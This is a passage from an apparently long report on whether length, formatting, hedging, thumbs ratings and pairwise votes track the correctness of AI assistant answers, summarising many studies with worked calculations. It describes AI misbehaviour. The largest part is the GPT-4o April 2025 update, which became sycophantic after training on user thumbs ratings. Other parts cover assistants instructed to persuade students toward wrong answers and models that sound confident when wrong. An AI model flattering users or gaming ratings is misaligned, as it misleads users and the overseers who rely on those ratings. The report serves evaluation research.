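| Headers | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | +16.8% |

These effects are modest for a single vote. Between two equally strong models, 11% higher odds would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. Longer answers also tend to contain more bold text and lists. When Zilinskas and colleagues tested bold text alone, its association was +27.0%, but this shrank as they added other features. None of these numbers measures the effect of bolding a phrase in an otherwise identical answer.

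The association with length was curved here too. One standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among answers shorter than the median, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer answers. Bold text was less strongly associated with winning in conversations with several turns (+3.1%) than in those with one (+15.8%). Users decide whether to continue a conversation, so this difference may reflect the kinds of questions they ask, not only how they read.

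Small effects on individual votes can still change a model's rank substantially when many models have similar scores. Controlling for formatting alone moved Mistral Large 2512 from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Controlling for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

If style control removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of capability than the raw ranking does. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. For the 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.717 with the raw ranking, 0.703 after controlling for formatting and 0.635 after controlling for all the features. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the corresponding correlations were 0.753, 0.741 and 0.664. Controlling for formatting lowered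 the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though every confidence interval for the change included zero. Controlling for all the features lowered it on all but a coding benchmark with only ten matching models.

Removing formatting did not bring the ranking closer to capability, and the data are too uncertain to show that it moved the ranking further away. Some of the models that moved most, including GPT-5.3, had no score on the Epoch index. The benchmarks also test correctness only indirectly, because they measure how models do on other questions, not whether the answers people voted on were right.

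### Bias or real quality

Style control can't separate a preference for length itself from a preference for qualities that make answers longer, such as completeness. If voters care only about completeness, and complete answers are longer, a regression that includes length but not completeness will give length a positive coefficient. The adjustment then removes part of the rating that a model earned by writing complete answers. If voters simply like long answers, the coefficient could be exactly the same, but the adjustment removes a bias. Li and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with the example of worked reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

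In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a language model, then used votes on the models' answers to improve it. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in the first round. One model's median answer then grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled rating rose more than any other model's, from 207 points below a reference model to 35 below. The longer answers could be a real improvement, since answers of 61 tokens may well have been too short to be useful. The voters might also have rewarded length in a way that the style adjustment did not fully remove. Across the ten models, changes in ratings had no clear relation to changes in benchmark scores (a correlation of −0.19), but ten models are too few to rule out a relation.

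A randomised experiment would separate the two explanations, and both Li and colleagues and Zilinskas and colleagues call for one. A simple test of formatting would show a random half of the site's voters the answers as written, and the other half the same words without bold text, headers or lists. Models that use a lot of formatting would win less often in the plain version if the formatting itself wins votes, and just as often if they were winning because their answers were better. Voters may have good reasons to prefer a well-organised answer, but formatting doesn't make its claims more correct.

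Length is harder to randomise because extra words usually bring extra content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature, such as length, list formatting or vagueness. They had people and preference models (models trained or prompted to predict which answer is better) choose between the versions. Across five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The preference models chose the wordier version about 60% of the time. But one lengthened answer about the benefits of exercise recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, which the short version does not. An experiment on length should therefore have experts confirm that both versions make the same claims.

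If a team already has expert labels, an easier check is to add correctness to the regression as another feature. The coefficient for length then describes how much voters favour longer answers among equally correct ones. It could still reflect completeness or clarity, but no longer any difference in how often longer answers are correct.

### A procedure for checking length against expert labels

1. Compare responses to the same question. The 400 responses in the running example are a random sample, so most questions probably appear only once. A team could choose 60 questions, generate five responses to each with the assistant's normal settings, and have experts label all 300. For every question with both right and wrong responses, calculate the AUROC of length, then average over the questions. A result near 0.5 means that longer responses to a question are no more and no less likely to be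 right overall, although a curved relation can also produce it.

2. Separate the tasks, such as factual questions, calculations and long explanations, and then separate easy questions from hard ones within each task. Use some of the responses to each question to estimate its difficulty and the others to study length. If the same responses serve both purposes, a question whose responses happened to be right will look easy, and length will appear to matter less than it does.

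3. Plot accuracy by length band, with the same number of responses in each band. Five bands of 80 responses would give a margin of error of about 10 points either way at an accuracy of 72%, and splitting each band into easy and hard questions would widen it to about 14. Three bands are often enough. Show refusals and responses that hit the length limit separately, since refusals are usually short and cut-off responses are always long. If the model writes out its reasoning, measure the reasoning and the final answer separately too.

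4. Check for a curve. If accuracy is 60% in the shortest third, 90% in the middle and 60% in the longest, length has an AUROC of 0.5 and looks useless, although it carries a lot of information. Splitting each question's responses into a shorter and a longer half would miss this pattern as well. Compare the middle band with both ends, or fit a logistic regression (a model that predicts the chance of a yes/no outcome) with length and length squared, and see whether the squared term improves predictions on labels that the team held back. If it does, the composite score should use length bands instead of raw length.

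5. Repeat the comparison for bold text, lists and headers, among responses to the same question that are also similar in length. Otherwise the formatting features will mostly measure length again.

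## How hedging and stated confidence relate to correctness

Hedging, like length, is easy to observe in a response. An answer that begins "I'm not sure, but I think" seems more likely to be wrong than one stated flatly, so a team might use hedging to decide which answers to check. How well this works depends on where the sign of confidence comes from.

Unprompted hedging is the doubt a model expresses in an ordinary answer. Stated confidence is how sure the model says it is when asked, as a percentage or in words. A team can calculate computed confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, or by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. The three can conflict. A model might answer "1961" without a hedge, say "80%" when asked how sure it is, and give a different year in half of its repeated attempts.

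### Measuring hedging

The simplest way to measure hedging is to count words from a list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short list that includes "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", and ignores a match if "not", "never" or a similar word appears in the three words before it. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) uses 70 phrases, including "relatively" and "somewhat", so "The lake is relatively shallow" counts as hedged under the longer list but not the shorter one. The shorter list doesn't include "I think" or "not sure", so "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure" counts as unhedged. It does include "may", so "aspirin may cause stomach bleeding" counts as hedged even though it describes a known risk.

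Lists of certainty words also misclassify sentences. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) tested one on interviews with the investor Ray Dalio. The list scored "never absolutely totally confident" as highly certain because it matched "never" and "absolutely" separately. It also matched "certain" in "a certain body" and "clear" in "sort of clear". Of the 547 sentences that the list marked as certain, a language model classed 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral. The model may have misclassified some of them, and interviews aren't chatbot answers, but the list's matches in the quoted phrases are clearly wrong. A negation filter would stop the first phrase from counting as certain but still wouldn't count it as doubt.

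Human raters can judge hedging from the whole sentence, but they need a precise rule. In Sadi and colleagues' study, two raters sorted answers into hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified, and assertive ("definitely"). They first agreed with a kappa of only 0.498. After rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers, they agreed on all 359 that both had scored. "Qualified" was the default for plain statements, but it also included weak hedges such as "likely" and "generally".

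A language model can also grade how confident a response sounds. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, used one to grade decisiveness, the probability that a reader would assign to a claim based only on the response's wording. On short answers, *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.884 between Gemini 2.5 Flash's grades and human ratings. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained a small model whose ratings were typically about 7 points from the average human rating on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with 14 for GPT-5. However, they had first discarded human ratings far from the average for each level of confidence, which removed much of the disagreement between raters.

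People disagree considerably about how much confidence a given phrase conveys. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages what range of confidence each phrase conveyed. English speakers' ranges were 23 points wide on average. Japanese speakers gave lower values to high-confidence phrases than speakers of the other six languages, so a scale built from English ratings may not suit an assistant that answers in Japanese.

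### Unprompted hedging and errors

Sadi and colleagues also recorded how often their five open-weight models hedged, on both the complete questions and those with a key detail missing. Leaving out abstentions and using the corrected labels, their percentages imply these counts:

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 969 |
| Total | 518 | 651 | 1,169 |

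Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. The odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high for wrong answers as for correct ones, after adjusting for differences between questions and between models (95% interval 1.53 to 3.93, p = 0.0002).

Wrong answers were hedged significantly more often than correct ones, but 75.3% of them had no hedge, and hedging, coded at three levels, predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56. Even a tiny difference is significant in a large enough sample, whereas AUROC depends on how much the two groups overlap, which a larger sample doesn't change. If one picks a wrong and a correct answer at random, only the wrong one has a hedge in 22% of pairs and only the correct one in 8%. The other 70% are ties, which count as half, so a yes/no hedge signal has an AUROC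 of 0.57. With a tenth as many answers and the same percentages, the difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points and would no longer be significant, but the AUROC would still be 0.57.

Rejecting every hedged answer would raise accuracy among the remaining answers from 55.7% to 59.8%, but it would also discard 72 correct answers. Hedging is a little more useful for deciding which answers to check first. An expert who read the 200 hedged answers would find 128 errors, compared with about 89 in 200 answers chosen at random.

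The questions with a missing detail are a harder test because a model has to guess what the question is about to answer it. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They stated an assumption or noted that something was missing in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

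Gemma 4 31B did not hedge in 60.8% of its wrong answers, and Nemotron 3 Super did not hedge in 82.5%. The prompt's instruction to give accurate and concise answers may have discouraged hedging, and some answers in the "not hedged" row contain "likely" or "generally". Both factors could make hedging look less informative than it is in ordinary use.

### When hedging carries more information

Hedging has been better at detecting unanswerable questions than wrong answers. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) counted hedge words in responses from Llama 2 (2023). In the version trained on human feedback, the count separated unanswerable questions, such as what colour of iPhone Einstein preferred, from similar answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.75. It could catch about half of the unanswerable questions while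 wrongly flagging 10% of the answerable ones. For correctness on ordinary questions, the average AUROC was 0.53. A question about Einstein's iPhone is recognisably odd, but nothing about an ordinary question shows that the model has learned the wrong answer to it.

Tao and colleagues repeated the test for correctness on newer models, and found that the prompt matters a great deal. This table gives the AUROC on SimpleQA for six of them:

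| Model | Unprompted hedging | Told to hedge if unsure | Stated percentage | Agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

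Unprompted hedging predicted correctness about as well as guessing for most of the models. Adding one instruction made hedging a good signal for Claude Sonnet 4 but barely changed it for GPT-5. Stated percentages predicted correctness for GPT-5 but not for Claude Sonnet 4, so a team can't assume that the best signal for one model is the best for another. The researchers counted a refusal as zero confidence, so part of each improvement may come from models refusing more often rather than hedging better. Refusals may also explain GPT-5 mini's score of 0.76, which fell to 0.54 on another set of questions.

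Particular phrases can be informative even when the overall signal is modest. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested two models in a format that separates what the model knows from what a supplied document says. A Qwen model was right 79.9% of the time when it wrote that it was confident or certain, and 28.3% when it wrote "not sure" or "possibly". For a Llama model, the figures were 70.9% and 30.0%. But the Qwen model used no such phrase in 67% of its answers, and 58.7% of those were right. Ranking answers from confident through unmarked to unsure gives an AUROC of about 0.62 for the Qwen model and 0.63 for the Llama model. These values are modest because the unmarked answers contain most, or at least a large share, of the errors.

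### Internal, stated and perceived confidence

Some researchers compare hedging with the model's internal confidence, since a model can't be expected to hedge over a mistake it makes consistently. Yona and colleagues estimated this confidence by sampling 20 more answers to each question. If 6 of them contradict the original answer, confidence is 0.7. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence, so a flat statement with a decisiveness of 1 would score 0.7. Hedging too much or too little lowers the score. The researchers averaged the scores evenly over all levels of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5.

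Faithfulness scores measure how well a model's stated confidence matches the consistency of its answers. In 2024, the models answered decisively by default and scored 0.52 to 0.57. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, but they still often hedged when their answers were consistent and sounded confident when their answers were inconsistent. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) still reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models. Even a high score wouldn't guarantee correctness, because a model that states the same falsehood every time without hedging is perfectly faithful.

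A model might still use hedges consistently, even if readers would interpret them differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, calculated the average internal confidence behind each phrase for 13 models on 11 question sets. For GPT-5, a phrase's average differed from the model's confidence in new sentences with that phrase by 0.11 within the same set and by 0.26 in other sets. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across sets, but much of this similarity came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A simple hedged/unhedged feature, calibrated separately for each task, therefore seems safer than a fine scale that ranks "probably" above "possibly".

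Computed confidence isn't always better calibrated than confidence expressed in words. Terranova and colleagues compared the methods by calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities had the smallest error, followed by agreement between samples, hedges, and stated percentages. In free-form answers, token probabilities had a larger error than hedges (0.54 against 0.49), perhaps because token probabilities partly measure how predictable the wording is. Both errors are too large to use either measure without recalibrating it.

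A badly calibrated confidence measure can still rank answers as well as a better calibrated one. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model picks it out from 24. GPT-4.1's token probabilities implied 97% confidence on average, although only 53% of its choices were right. When asked separately how likely each piece was, it gave its choice 55% on average. The AUROC was almost the same for token probabilities (0.64) and stated confidence (0.65), and neither is high. Adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%, but these errors hardly affected stated confidence, because the models moved most of it to a lookalike instead of spreading it over several pieces.

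### How readers respond to hedges

In the same study, 210 people read recorded conversations from the puzzle and decided whether to accept the AI's moves, about 36% of which were correct. Most participants couldn't see the board. Each group read a different version of the AI's messages.

| Message | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| Describes the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
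| Also hedges, on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Also hedges, when the AI's own confidence is low | 60% | 50% |

For the third row, the researchers knew which moves were wrong and added hedges to about half of them. On those moves, acceptance was 34%, down from 59% with the description alone. A real assistant can't hedge this way, because it would have to know which of its answers were wrong.

Hedges based on the AI's own confidence worked much less well. Acceptance of the errors they marked fell from 57% to 41%, which could be due to chance, while acceptance of the correct moves they marked fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of unmarked errors rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. Readers may have taken the absence of a hedge as reassurance, but the researchers did not test this rise for significance. Among readers who saw the perfectly placed hedges, acceptance of unmarked errors fell from 51%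 to 37%.

The AI's confidence had an AUROC of 0.5 on the moves in this experiment, so its hedges were hardly better than random. Of the moves it hedged, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. The experiment therefore shows the harm that badly placed hedges can do. A model with confidence that tracked correctness better might help its readers more.

### Hedging in a composite score

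A composite score that subtracts points for hedging would, other things being equal, rank the 390 unhedged wrong answers in Sadi and colleagues' data above the 72 hedged correct ones. Deleting "I think" from a wrong answer would raise its score without correcting anything. A team that chose prompts or models by this score would tend to get more assertive answers, and user ratings could add to the effect, since raters often prefer such answers (as the next section explains).

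A metric that adds points for hedging rewards a model that starts every response with "I'm not certain, but", even though those hedges carry no information about which responses are wrong. Hedges can also express politeness. The grading rubric in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) gives up to four points for phrases such as "I think" and "it depends" because they show openness to other views. A model trained to be polite in this way may use them even in answers that it gets right every time.

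With expert labels, a team can instead reward wording that matches correctness. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the confidence a response conveys and its label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. In the running example, 72% of answers are correct. If readers take a plain answer as 90% sure and a hedged one as 50% sure, hedging nothing scores 0.23, hedging everything scores 0.25, and hedging half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the correct ones scores 0.17.

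The team could calculate this for the 400 labelled responses but not for the other 20,000. For those, hedging can only be one feature of the composite score, and the team should set its weight using the labels rather than assumptions about how a careful answer should sound. For a model like GPT-5 in Tao and colleagues' test, the right weight for unprompted hedging may be close to zero.

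## How user ratings relate to correctness

Many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, so ratings cost a team almost nothing to collect. But for a thumbs-down to mark a wrong answer, the user has to notice the error and click. Most users never click, and many who do click haven't noticed the error. These two problems bias the average rating in different ways.

### Who rates

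*Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool that writes reports on scientific questions from published papers. Over nine weeks, 8,219 visitors asked it roughly 30,200 questions and left 2,433 thumbs ratings, about one for every 12 questions. Of these ratings, 85% were positive. If each rating belongs to a different report, the share of reports that satisfied their readers could be anywhere from 7% (if none of the unrated reports did) to 99% (if all of them did).

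The average rating is accurate only if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate. The assistant in the running example is right 72% of the time. The calculation below covers 10,000 of its answers, assumes for now that users recognise every error, and uses invented figures for how often users leave a rating.

| Correct answers rated | Wrong answers rated | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share positive |
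|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 576 | 224 | 72% |
| 10% | 5% | 720 | 140 | 84% |
| 5% | 10% | 360 | 280 | 56% |

The general rule is simplest in odds:

odds of a positive rating = (rating rate for correct answers / rating rate for wrong answers) × odds of a correct answer

Suppose 7,200 of 10,000 answers are correct, and users rate correct answers positively and wrong ones negatively. If they rate correct answers twice as often as wrong ones, the odds of a positive rating are 5.14, double the 2.57 odds of a correct answer. This means 84% of ratings are positive, although only 72% of answers are correct. Collecting more ratings at the same rates would narrow the confidence interval around 84% but wouldn't move the estimate closer to 72%.

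Changes in the positive share are a more reliable guide to accuracy than its level, as long as the ratio of the two rating rates stays constant. With a ratio of 2, a fall in accuracy from 72% to 60% would lower the positive share from 84% to 75%. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude, also treats changes over time as informative, but warns that the levels don't carry over to ordinary traffic because the raters selected themselves. About 76% of the ratings were positive in October 2024 and 73% in November. A redesign of the buttons could change the ratio. If the ratio rose from 1 to 2 while accuracy fell from 72% to 60%, the positive share would rise from 72% to 75%.

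The direction of the bias seems to depend on how users give feedback. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to label satisfaction and dissatisfaction in users' messages from 148,715 multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in only 5,447, the reverse of the pattern in the thumbs data. The products and users differ between the two datasets, and GPT-4's labels for dissatisfaction agreed only moderately with human ones (a kappa of 0.50). But it is also reasonable to expect more written complaints than written praise, because users who get a bad answer often have to write again to get it fixed, while those who get a good one can just leave.

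Frequent raters can also dominate the data. In a survey of 526 ChatGPT users, *Constraining Participation* (2024) found that 23 said they gave thumbs feedback every time they used it and another 92 said most times. If those people ask unusual questions or apply unusual standards, the ratings will be skewed toward them.

Without expert labels, a team can't correct for selective rating from the ratings alone. It observes two numbers, the thumbs-ups and the thumbs-downs per answer, but has three unknowns, the share of good answers and the rating rates for good and bad ones. The 720 thumbs-ups and 140 thumbs-downs in the table would fit an accuracy of 72%, but they would fit an accuracy of 50% equally well if users rated 14.4% of correct answers and 2.8% of wrong ones. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) adds a loose prior assumption about the rating rates. In simulations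 on a public dataset, its estimates came within 4 to 13 points of the true average quality, though an error of 13 points would hide most differences between two versions of an assistant.

A team can measure the bias by using expert labels to compare the accuracy of rated and unrated responses. At Scholar QA's rate, only about 32 of the 400 labelled responses in the running example would have a rating, so the team would need to label extra rated ones. The composite score should treat "no rating" as a separate value, because a missing rating is neither a thumbs-up nor a neutral verdict.

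### Whether users notice errors

An early test, from autumn 2023, suggested that users hardly notice errors. Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, wrote four versions of the answer to each of ten questions, two correct and two with planted errors. One of each pair cited a source. One wrong version advised a hiker who likes Malbec to visit Penedès in Spain, where wineries don't make that wine. Each of 96 crowd workers rated one version of the answer to each question.

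The errors had no significant effect on satisfaction (p = 0.31) or on confidence in the answer's accuracy (p = 0.24). The researchers also report no effect on perceived correctness, but the p-value they list for it is 0.014, below their threshold of 0.05. Workers may therefore have noticed some errors without being less satisfied with the answers. They did tend to be more satisfied with answers they thought were correct (correlation of 0.63). Workers said they knew little about most of the topics, which probably made the errors hard to spot.

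In a larger experiment, people could, on average, tell correct answers from hallucinations. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 general-knowledge questions each, with answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some answers were correct and others were hallucinations that the researchers had prompted the models to write. Four of the five groups also saw two or four refusals. On a five-point scale, participants rated hallucinations about 0.8 points lower than correct answers for accuracy and about 0.75 points lower for satisfaction.

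Users disliked refusals far more than errors. The published averages imply satisfaction of about 3.8 for correct answers and 3.0 for hallucinations, while refusals scored between 1.2 and 1.9. Giving a reason for the refusal, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were frequent. Suppose an assistant answers 72 of 100 questions correctly. If it guesses wrongly on the other 28, its average rating by these figures would be about 3.6. If it instead refuses those 28 without giving a reason, it would make no errors, but its average rating would fall to about 3.1.

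Rating the whole session might be fairer to a cautious assistant. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants to evaluate the system at the end, the groups that had seen refusals rated it about the same as the group that had seen none did, except that people who strongly disliked ambiguity preferred the system that never refused.

In both experiments, participants rated answers without finding out what was true. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much learning the truth matters. Students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed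 with the student, and the researchers recorded how often students switched to its answer.

| | Earlier advice all right | Half right | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: students learn the correct answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: students do not | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: students learn the correct answers | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: students do not | 38% | – | 48% |

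The last question in Experiments 1 and 2 was one that the student felt unsure about. In Experiment 3 it was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so everyone who switched went from right to wrong. Experiment 3 also assigned students to feedback or no feedback at random, so differences between the groups of recruits can't explain its results. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong all four times persuaded students at least as often as one that had been right every time (48% versus 38%, a gap that could be chance).

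The students' ratings also changed with feedback. When they learned the correct answers, they rated the reliability of the three assistants at 4.1, 3.9 and 2.5 out of 7, in the order of the table. When they didn't, they gave ratings of 4.5, 3.9 and 3.9, so the assistant that was always wrong got the same rating as the one that was right half the time. The differences between these three ratings weren't significant.

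Users did catch some errors. In the first conversation, before students had a track record to judge the assistant by, they accepted 84% of its true answers and 57% of its false ones on questions they felt confident about. People seem to catch errors on topics they already know something about, but they often ask chatbots about things they don't know. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to end up with the right answer.

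These experiments used tricky questions and an assistant instructed to persuade, so the percentages won't carry over to an ordinary product. The effect of feedback probably will, because it depends on what users know, not on the instruction to persuade. When the outcome becomes clear later, a team could ask for the rating then, for example after the code has run or the user has tried the repair. Comparing those ratings with users' immediate ratings would show how much the immediate ratings missed.

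### Which traits votes reward

Users who vote between two answers can compare a wrong answer with another one, which they can't do when they give a single answer a thumbs up or down. Their votes still depend only partly on correctness. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark which of the two answers had more of each trait, and compared these marks with the votes.

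| The answer… | Strength |
|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| refuses to answer | −0.05 |

Strength is kappa multiplied by relevance, the share of pairs in which the two answers differ on the trait. It would be easy to read the table as showing that voters care more about verbosity than truth, but a trait can also have a low strength because the answers seldom differ on it. Suppose that one answer is more correct than the other in 30% of pairs and more verbose in 90%. The strengths would then imply kappas of 0.37 and 0.18. Because Findeis and colleagues set chance agreement at 50%, voters would be choosing the more correct answer in 68% of the pairs that differ in correctness, and the more verbose one in only 59% of those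 that differ in length. (The shares of 30% and 90% are invented.)

User votes are a weak proxy for correctness because they depend mostly on other things. The traits that influence votes also overlap, as they did in the French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, and a language model's rating of which answer is more correct is itself a proxy.

Expertise only slightly reduces the influence of verbosity on ratings. In MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts judged the same pairs of responses, verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts and 0.37 for non-experts.

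*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows that a survey of what users value is a poor guide to what their ratings measure, even if users honestly believe that they reward accuracy. The paper analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people first said what mattered to them in an AI model's responses and then rated 29,347 responses. Being factual and informative scored 88.7 out of 100 for importance, almost level with helpfulness, which scored highest. Yet length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text features designed to match the attributes people said they valued. None of those text features checks facts, so the result doesn't show that people ignored the truth.

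Confident wording can hide errors from the people looking for them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, asked crowdworkers to mark errors, and carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings, which could mean that confidence impresses raters or that better answers sound more confident. In a separate test of 900 outputs, refusals lowered quality scores more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered them much less.

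Users also object less often when an assistant agrees with them. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) measured how often real users objected after an assistant challenged or endorsed what they had said, and used a language model to judge whether the assistant was right. Users objected to 19.3% of correct challenges and 23.8% of incorrect ones, but to only 7.2% of correct endorsements and 12.2% of incorrect ones. Being wrong therefore added about 5 percentage points to the objection rate, while disagreeing with the user added about 12. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged correctness on 150 of the challenges instead, the gap was wider, with objections to 14% of correct challenges and 27% of incorrect ones, so users may notice errors more than the main figures suggest. Still, a model would draw fewer objections by agreeing with users than by correcting them.

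### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of user ratings misleading a company. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning: the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

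In its early assessment, OpenAI wrote that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much the thumbs signal contributed compared with the other changes.

The automated evaluations and the small user trial both looked good before the launch. The evaluations were fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and none of them tracked sycophancy. The trial was an A/B test that compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

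The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared because thumbs ratings were part of both the model's training and the evaluation of that training. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups by agreeing with people would pass such a test easily. (A later section covers optimising for a proxy.) The expert testers were the only independent check. Some of them had concerns about the model's tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.

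The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems such as hallucination and deception block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to consider an opt-in trial phase for some releases.

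### What complaints add

A thumbs-down can still provide a good deal of information when the average rating provides little. Suppose users rate 8% of the correct answers and 8% of the wrong ones in the set of 10,000, and give a thumbs-up to 90% of the correct answers they rate and 75% of the wrong ones. These rates are invented, but they produce an average rating close to Scholar QA's.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
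|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 518 | 168 | 686 |
| Thumbs-down | 58 | 56 | 114 |
| Total | 576 | 224 | 800 |

The positive share of ratings is 86%, which is 14 points above the true accuracy even though nobody rated selectively. A thumbs-up is weak evidence of correctness, since 76% of answers with one are correct, compared with 72% overall. But 49% of answers with a thumbs-down are wrong, compared with 28% overall. An expert who read all 114 answers with a thumbs-down would find 56 errors, compared with about 32 in a random sample of the same size. Those 56 are only 2% of the assistant's 2,800 errors, so thumbs-downs are useful for finding errors but not for estimating the total.

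Written comments are even more useful because they can identify the error. Singh and colleagues read 383 neutral or negative comments on Scholar QA's reports. The most common complaint was a lack of detail, followed by incorrect or missing references. One user noted that the first cited source was about rabbits, not rats, getting cholesterol from their diet. Another said that an answer about mobilisation techniques discussed exercise therapy instead. An expert could check either complaint in minutes, but finding the same faults without the comments might require reading every source in a report of about 2,400 words.

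Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether user comments contain information that a language model lacks. They planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping one software library for another, and asked two models to improve the answers with or without a simulated user's comment. They repeated the comparison on 1,000 answers that real users had complained about. A stronger model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem.

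| | Fixed without comment | Fixed with comment |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

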